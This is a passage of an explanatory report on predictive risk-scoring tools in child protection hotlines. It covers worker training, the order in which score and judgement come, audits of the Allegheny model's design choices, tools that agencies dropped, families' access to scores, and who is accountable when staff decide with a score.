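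The guessing exercise is an organised version of a game Allegheny's screeners had invented themselves. A worker who can usually predict scores has more reason to take a surprising one seriously, since it may mean that she overlooked a record or that the tool did not take one into account. The exercise would not, however, teach her whether a score was right. The researchers did not plan to develop the exercises fully for Allegheny, because they expected their work with staff to show a need for a different kind of tool.

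*Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023) tested the general idea of training through practice in a randomised online experiment, in which novices practised child maltreatment screening with an AI model's predictions. The researchers define "critical use" as weighing a prediction against knowledge that the worker has and the model lacks. Under this definition, critical use depends on how a worker reaches a decision, not on whether the child was later removed.

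After practising, the novices disagreed with the model in patterns similar to those of experienced workers. Their written explanations showed that they had learned when to rely on the model by using the stories in the referrals, which it could not read. Some of what experienced staff know about using a score may therefore be teachable in much less time than it takes to learn on the job.

Novices who resembled experienced workers were not necessarily right. Nobody could tell from the corrected Allegheny data whether the workers or the score had been more accurate, so novices who copied the workers' pattern may have picked up their mistakes too. The experiment also gave people a written story, whereas a hotline screener has to get the story from a frightened or angry caller and may be blamed for the decision.

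The choice of feedback matters a great deal in this kind of training. If the software marks a decision as correct whenever it matches a later removal, it teaches workers to imitate the model, as the 2022 paper warns. Single outcomes also teach very little. Suppose a trainee sees 50 old referrals that scored 20, and the true removal rate is 35 percent. The rate among her 50 could easily be anywhere from 22 to 48 percent:

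0.35 ± 1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 / 50)

That is still enough to teach her that a 20 does not mean removal is likely.

*Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experimental study of people learning to diagnose cancer, argues that AI help during training and AI help during the task reinforce each other, because learners who start with a better understanding of the task can better evaluate each prediction. This should apply only partly to hotlines, because trainers often have no correct answer to show learners about whether to visit a family, as they would for a cancer diagnosis.

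### Deciding before the score appears

Showing the score last is meant to protect a worker's own judgement. The best test of this comes from animal medicine. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw an AI tool's estimates from the start, while the others had to record a provisional diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the estimates.

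Radiologists who made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their answers after seeing it. They also found it less useful. Delaying the advice therefore reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, which mattered because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists. Still, those who saw the advice from the start were only slightly more accurate, because they also accepted more of the AI's mistakes.

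Order hardly mattered for critical or life-threatening findings, which suggests that it may matter less when a worker faces an obvious emergency. The result could also be specific to these few radiologists, and earlier experiments with lay people had mixed results. According to Fogliato and colleagues, one found a marginal gain from deciding first, one found no difference, and one found that people who decided first accepted fewer of the AI's errors.

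The radiologists' reluctance to change their diagnoses looks much like that of the Douglas teams, who changed only two recorded decisions after seeing a score. It also shows that people can stick to a first judgment without having reached it through group discussion. But a Douglas team opens the score after minutes of discussion, while a radiologist who diagnoses first has only her own notes to defend.

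Recording a judgement first did not make the radiologists slower, so the usual complaint that extra steps take time may not apply. Other ways of making people think, such as a deliberately slow display, have taken extra time. A recorded first judgement also lets an agency check whether the score changed that judgement. Managers who want both that record and more influence for the scores could ask each team member to note a private opinion, then show the score before the discussion, though none of the child protection studies tried this.

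The experiment found one unexpected drawback. When radiologists who had diagnosed first disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. *Doubting AI Predictions*, by De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and Dubrawski, proposes software that would recommend a particular colleague to consult when some experts are likely to disagree with a prediction. Allegheny's supervisors differed in how often they overrode the high-risk default, so a second supervisor could well have a different view. But supervisors who make a decision every six minutes have little time to advise one another, so an agency would have to limit such requests to a few close calls.

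### Changing what the tool provides

Better explanations cannot help much if the score predicts a different kind of risk from the one caseworkers are judging. All five Allegheny workers whom researchers asked about this agreed that their tool did. One objected to treating a parent's use of mental health services as a bad sign when it could mean that the parent was getting proper care.

In Larimer County, Zytek and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the model's prediction target was unhelpful, because the developers had designed the model to provide relevant information. But that is what the developers intended, and staff might not have agreed that the information was relevant. One of the three teams said it did not know enough about what the score meant to use it accurately.

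A shorter forecast would be closer to what screeners judge. One supervisor suggested counting only outcomes within 90 days, since a child may enter care a year later for a reason nobody at the hotline could have predicted, such as a single mother's death. But removals within 90 days are rarer than removals within two years, so developers would have fewer cases for training the model. Earlier removals also probably depend more on the current crisis, which the databases cover least. The county reasonably argues that a tool should add what workers miss, even if that makes its forecast less like theirs.

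The county could settle some of this by asking staff to help choose what a model will predict before anyone builds it. Saxena and Guha note that designers of such systems seldom involve people with expertise in the field. Workers could say which events would change their decisions, and analysts could say which of those events they can predict from the records. If they can predict none of them, the agency should not buy a predictive model for that decision.

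Some workers wanted help justifying decisions more than help making them. A screener has to persuade a supervisor, and a supervisor may have to defend closing a high-scoring referral. One screener asked for a timeline of a family's earlier scores. If a score had risen from 9 to 16 since the last call, she could look for what had changed and tell her supervisor whether it mattered. Kawakami and colleagues suggest thinking of such tools as a way for staff to communicate with each other about a case.

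A tool that helps caseworkers justify their decisions could easily end up helping them rationalise those decisions. The Douglas teams gave reasons for dismissing scores without any such tool, and some of those reasons were wrong. A form on which staff had to enter a specific fact and its source would be harder to misuse than one that let them pick a convenient item from a list of the model's inputs.

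### Feedback without surveillance

Allegheny's supervisors already write down their reasons for overriding the high-risk default, but many felt that nobody used these explanations. Workers agreed less about whether they wanted to know how their own decisions had turned out, though four of the six who discussed it thought this would help. One screener looked forward to competing with colleagues, and a supervisor hoped for praise because the feedback staff received was usually negative.

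The other two did not want the feedback. "Once it leaves the call center, I'm done with it," one supervisor said. Both feared that managers would use the results against them, even though the researchers had asked everyone to imagine feedback that only they could see. The monthly meetings about overrides had given them good reason to be suspicious. An agency could reduce the risk by sending individual results only to the worker and giving managers totals for the whole hotline, but it would have to follow this rule for some time before staff trusted it.

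Workers also criticised the proposed measure. The sketch compared their decisions with later removals and repeat referrals, and counted it as a success if a child they had investigated was later removed. One screener pointed out that the purpose of an investigation is to avoid a removal. She also thought removal could be right in a severe case, so counting every removal as a failure would be no better. She preferred to see how often her supervisor had agreed with her recommendations. Agreement doesn't measure the quality of a decision, but she could see it the same day and learn which arguments her supervisor found weak.

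Feedback to developers has a better record than feedback to workers, since Allegheny has already changed its tool partly because of what screeners said. Override forms could collect this kind of feedback routinely. If 40 supervisors in a year write that a parent with a long record no longer lives with the child, the developers have a reason to collect data on whether parents live with the child and test whether it improves the score. Staff would also need to hear what came of their reports. Kawakami and colleagues recommend giving workers time to learn from feedback. A busy hotline would have to find that time by hiring more staff or spending less time on each call.

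## Case histories and rules: who answers for a decision made with a score

Staff who write down why they disagreed with a score also leave a record that others can use against them if a child is later hurt. Allegheny County told the Associated Press that its social workers are ultimately responsible for deciding which families to investigate, because they can override the tool. New York City's agency likewise says that staff, never a machine, decide what happens to a family. Holding workers responsible is fair only if they control the choices that matter, and in several documented cases managers and developers had already made many of those choices.

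### Three tools that agencies dropped

Los Angeles County's child protection department developed Project AURA with the software company SAS and finished the pilot in October 2014. The tool was meant to identify children likely to suffer a tragic outcome. Nash (2017) reported to the county's supervisors in *Examination of Using Structured Decision Making and Predictive Analytics* that it correctly identified 171 high-risk cases but also produced 3,829 false alarms. Only about 4 in 100 warnings were therefore right. Nash, a retired judge who ran the county's Office of Child Protection, also objected that SAS kept the formula secret.

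Illinois gave caseworkers Rapid Safety Feedback, a tool that scored children from 1 to 100. Miller (2017), in *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program*, quotes the Chicago Tribune's finding that more than 4,100 children had received a "90 percent or greater probability of death or injury" within two years. For 369 of them, all under nine, the figure was 100 percent. If these probabilities had been accurate, about 3,700 of the 4,100 children would have been killed or badly hurt. A 17-month-old girl died without having received a high score, although the agency had investigated her family at least ten times. The agency's director ended the program in December 2017 because it "didn't seem to be predicting much", according to the Associated Press (2017).

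The developer, Eckerd Connects, blamed errors in the state's data. It said that a score showed how closely a case resembled past cases of severe harm, not how likely the child was to be harmed. It also said that the wording on the agency's screen had been confusing. It had recommended that trained reviewers, not frontline caseworkers, use the scores. Caseworkers could not have known any of this from a screen that showed a 90 percent probability of death or injury. Both the agency and the developer contributed to the failure, and the caseworkers had to deal with the alerts.

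Oregon introduced a statewide screening tool modelled on Allegheny's in 2018. Its developers included the child's race in the calculation and then applied a "fairness correction" intended to reduce racial bias. The state dropped the tool in June 2022 over concerns about equity, two months after an Associated Press investigation of such tools, according to the AP's *Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities*.

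| Tool | Main reason for dropping it | Evidence that workers' distrust mattered |
|---|---|---|
| AURA, Los Angeles County | Too many false alarms, secret formula | None in Nash's account |
| Rapid Safety Feedback, Illinois | Poor predictions | Some: alerts alarmed and overwhelmed caseworkers |
| Oregon's screening tool | Concerns about equity | None in the news reports |

The Chronicle of Social Change lists the caseworkers' alarm as one of three apparent factors in the Illinois decision, along with the missed deaths and a contract awarded without competitive bids. Caseworkers could be overwhelmed by alerts without distrusting them, since one who believed every warning would have been more overwhelmed than one who ignored them.

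Los Angeles provides better evidence that distrust alone doesn't make an agency drop a tool. Nash found that distrust of Structured Decision Making, the older set of forms, was widespread among caseworkers. Several said they completed the forms because they "have to", often after they had already decided. The county kept the forms and planned to retrain the staff. It also returned to predictive models, starting a pilot of a different one in August 2021.

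### A high score and conflicting instructions

The county had asked for Nash's report after an eleven-year-old boy died in August 2016. In each of four earlier investigations, the risk form had rated his family as likely to be reported again. Nash concluded that the form "got it right" and asked what the department had done, or should have done, with the rating.

The department's instructions did not give workers a clear answer. The form's manual recommended opening a case for every family rated high or very high, unless staff recorded a reason not to. But a 2010 department memo told workers to open a case for a child only if they had confirmed an allegation. Department policy required a senior manager to review a high-risk referral before staff closed it as inconclusive, but not before they closed it as unfounded.

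Workers seem to have followed the memo. Nash examined referrals from 2012 to 2016 involving children who died or suffered a critical incident. Among those rated high or very high, staff had opened a case for 304 of 471 children when they confirmed the allegation, but for only 5 of 167 when they did not. This suggests that the rule about allegations mattered much more than the rating in decisions to open a case. Because all of these children came to harm, the figures cannot show how often a high rating was a false alarm or whether opening a case would have helped.

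A caseworker who closed such a referral overrode the form's recommendation because department policy required it. In an earlier internal review of 15 cases, the county had identified the use of the forms as a contributing factor in nine, citing overridden results among the reasons. A reviewer who looks only at the rating and the decision can mistake a required override for a caseworker's error.

### Design choices as policy

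Developers and managers also make choices that workers never see. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), an audit of the Allegheny tool by researchers from the ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, argues that many of these choices are policy decisions that the developers treated as technical. In a footnote to their 2017 report, for example, the developers called a cut-off they used to select variables "rather arbitrary". The auditors had records of referrals from 2010 to 2014, three months of scores from early 2021 and the model's weights. They concentrated on three choices.

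The first choice was to judge a household by its highest-scoring child. The auditors imagine a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15 who score 5, 10 and 18. The caller is worried about the youngest, but the oldest child's score puts the whole referral under the high-risk protocol. The county could have shown all three scores instead, or only the score of the child in the allegation. Under the rule it chose, 33 percent of Black households in the data would have counted as high risk, compared with 20 percent of other households. Family size did not explain the gap, since Black households also scored higher than other households with the same number of children.

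The developers also chose to include records from juvenile probation and behavioural health services. The auditors rebuilt the model without the probation records and compared the two versions by AUC, the developers' main measure of accuracy. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen child who is later removed above one who is not. Without the probation records, AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737, or two fewer correct rankings in every thousand pairs. But the share of families with a probation record who were labelled high risk fell by over 10 percent. In matched examples, a record of behavioural health treatment for the alleged perpetrator added between zero and three points to a score.

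The third choice was to count some records no matter how old they were. The model used variables for whether anyone on a referral had *ever* been in the county jail or on juvenile probation. The jail variable applied to 65 percent of Black households and 40 percent of others. Removing all the "ever" variables also lowered the AUC by only 0.002.

The audit gives strong evidence that accuracy did not settle these choices. If two models rank children almost equally well but select different families for investigation, someone has to decide which families should bear that burden. The same developers left criminal history and postcodes out of their Los Angeles model because of community concerns about racial bias, but kept using them in Allegheny. It is harder to say which version would protect children better, because AUC is an average over all children, and a small change in it could hide a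 larger change in accuracy for the few in most danger. The auditors also measured how well the models predicted removal from the home, not harm, and they tested an earlier version of the model than the one in use when they published.

The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 but had received none by publication. The county also declined to answer the Associated Press's detailed questions about the auditors' criticisms, but it defended using data related to disability, saying such data can help predict outcomes and that parents with disabilities may need extra support. The developers said the footnote about the arbitrary cut-off referred to early work with more than 800 variables. In these replies, neither the county nor the developers explained why the county should keep variables that add so little accuracy.

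The county gave its critics the data and weights they needed for the audit. Nobody could have worked out how a screener would have decided thousands of old referrals if she hadn't known about a jail record. A model can therefore make an agency's policy easier to examine than it would be under human judgement alone, provided the agency gives outsiders access.

### New York City's hidden ranking

New York City's Administration for Children's Services uses a predictive model later, after an investigation has begun. Its own analysts built the model, which it introduced in 2018. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) describes how it works. On the tenth day of an investigation, the model estimates each child's chance of being the subject of a confirmed allegation of physical or sexual abuse in the next 24 months. It ranks investigations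 by their highest-risk child. A quality assurance unit then reviews about 3,000 of the year's 50,000 investigations, starting with the highest-ranked.

If reviewers find gaps in the investigators' work, they contact the field office and check that the gaps have been filled. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) reports that a senior specialist can also tell investigators to take steps they might otherwise have skipped, such as interviewing relatives or consulting the agency's lawyers. A family may face more questions because of the ranking, even though the model does not decide whether to remove a child.

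The Markup reported that the agency does not tell families, their lawyers or its caseworkers when the model flags a case. According to the city's 2026 disclosure, even the reviewers don't see the scores. Investigators therefore can't feel the pressure that Allegheny's staff feel to agree with a score. But the people who know a family also have no chance to point out that an old record is wrong or that a dangerous relative has moved out. The ranking and the unit's capacity determine which cases are reviewed, and nobody involved in a case can check its ranking.

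The agency has published more about the model since The Markup's investigation. The Markup obtained an internal audit describing 279 variables, including the family's neighbourhood and the mother's age, in a model trained on cases from 2013 and 2014. By March 2026, the agency had retrained it on investigations from 2012 to 2022. Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026) still gave the older dates in August and criticised the city's disclosures for lacking detail about training data and how caseworkers use the tools. The criticism about training data is partly out of date, but the disclosure does not list the model's variables.

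The internal audit acknowledged that the data probably contained some bias and that predictions of severe harm were "more likely to be incorrect than correct". It also found that the model identified past cases of harm better than the agency's earlier criteria, such as whether a child was under one year old. Because severe harm is rare, a model can improve on those criteria and still be wrong in most of the cases it flags. The agency has not studied whether the extra reviews protect children or lead to more removals. A spokesperson told The Markup that an experiment was not feasible.

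The agency could also estimate the effect of a review without an experiment. The unit can review only a limited number of cases, so some families just miss being selected. The agency could compare what happens to them with what happens to families who ranked slightly higher and were reviewed. The two groups should be at almost the same risk, so a large difference in later injuries or removals would probably come from the review.

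The agency now reports six algorithmic tools. One, first used in February 2025, scores children about 100 days after their families start receiving preventive services. Senior staff use the scores to decide which planning meetings need a specialist. The disclosure says the tool supports families' voice in decisions but does not mention telling them about the score.

### What families can find out

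Access to scores varies by county. Allegheny refuses to give them to families. Robin Frank, a lawyer for parents there, told the Associated Press that the county resisted even when a judge demanded a score, and that it said it did not want to influence the case. The concern is reasonable, since high scores swayed lawyers and judges in Trail's experiment. But Frank also recalled hearing a social worker discuss a mother's score in court in about 2018. County officials said they could not imagine how that could have happened. Families who cannot see their scores have no way to settle such a dispute.

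In 2022, Douglas County said it would share scores with families who asked, and Larimer County planned to share them too. A Larimer manager said it would be unethical not to.

The score alone would not help a parent much. Even with the model's weights, which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2020) offers on request, she could not check her score without the records the county entered for everyone on the referral. With those records, she could point out, for example, that a jail booking belonged to someone else with the same name.

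A right of appeal is hard to apply to hotline decisions because they have to be made quickly. Letting a family contest a score before an investigator visits would delay help for a child who may be in danger. An appeal after the visit can't undo it, but could lead the agency to correct the family's records before the next referral. Appeals would be more useful for slower decisions, such as whether a family needs months of monitoring.

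A couple near Pittsburgh, who both have disabilities, brought their baby daughter to hospital with dehydration, and the county took her into foster care. They don't know whether the tool gave them a high score, or what part it played in the decision. Their lawyer filed a federal civil rights complaint in October 2022, and by March 2023 the Justice Department was investigating whether the tool discriminated against people with disabilities or other protected groups. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, a public agency must not discriminate against disabled people, even if a person makes the final decision.

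### Laws on notice and oversight

New York City's Local Law 35 requires agencies to report their algorithmic tools each year. In the 2026 report, 19 agencies listed 86 tools. But a parent who reads that the city has a model still doesn't know whether it selected her case. Alex Foard said at a public meeting in 2024 that whether an agency tells individuals depends on its own policies (citymeetings.nyc, *Discussion on mechanisms for informing the public about AI/ADS decisions*, 2024).

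State auditors have found New York City's oversight of AI incomplete. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that agencies still decide for themselves which tools to disclose, that some risk assessments are voluntary, and that the public has no formal way to raise concerns. Laws that the City Council passed in 2025 require a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability to evaluate tools and set up a complaints process. The office was due by June 2026. By September, the city had budgeted for six posts but announced nothing more about the office's work.

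A proposed state law, the Digital Fairness Act, would go further by requiring agencies to complete a civil rights audit before using an automated decision tool, tell the people affected, and let them contest the decision. Its effect on child protection would depend on what counts as a decision, since New York City's agency could argue that its model only selects cases for review.

The European Union's AI Act deals more directly with the worker's position. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay alert to automation bias and disregard or reverse a result. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing whether people qualify for public benefits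 and services, but does not name child protection screening, so it may not cover a hotline score. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

Allegheny's hotline would have struggled to meet such a standard in 2021, when researchers found that supervisors had the authority to override the tool but little training in how it worked.

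### When a human makes the final decision

In the invented case of the hungry boy, suppose his sister scores 18, so the high-risk protocol applies. The supervisor sees only a notice and can't tell that the sister's score triggered it or that their father's old jail booking raised the score. She doubts the family needs a visit. But to close the referral, she would have to write her reasons and add to the override rate that managers discuss each month, so she leaves the default in place. The investigator finds an aunt sleeps at the home every night and the children are safe.

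The supervisor made the final decision, but she controlled only part of what led to it:

| Choice | Who can explain it |
|---|---|
| Asking the caller who looks after the children at night | Screener |
| Overriding the default or leaving it in place | Supervisor |
| Using the highest score in the household, and a cut-off of 18 | County managers, with the developers |
| Counting the jail record of a father who has moved away | Developers, and the managers who approved the model |
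| Keeping the jail record accurate | The agency that supplied it |

Some managers could not explain how their tools worked either. The director of Los Angeles County's child protection department told the Associated Press that the workings of its newer tool were "beyond our expertise and experience". A Larimer County spokeswoman said the county did not have details of the variables and weights in its tool. Both counties referred questions to the developers, who do not answer to local voters. The developers replied that they publish a description of the data and methods for every model that an agency fully adopts.

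Leaving the final decision to a person still has some value. During the software fault, Allegheny's staff caught many scores that were too low and that an automatic system would have let through. But a worker who can catch such errors can't necessarily answer for the whole decision. If an agency calls her ultimately responsible, a family's complaint about the cut-off or the jail record may go to someone who can't change either.

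Override records can also distribute blame unfairly, because a supervisor who follows the default and orders a needless visit never has to explain why. Nash's standards for predictive models include monitoring the balance between false positives and false negatives. To do that for workers' decisions, managers would have to review a random sample of the cases where staff agreed with the tool, as well as those where they disagreed. They would also need an evaluator who did not build or manage the tool.
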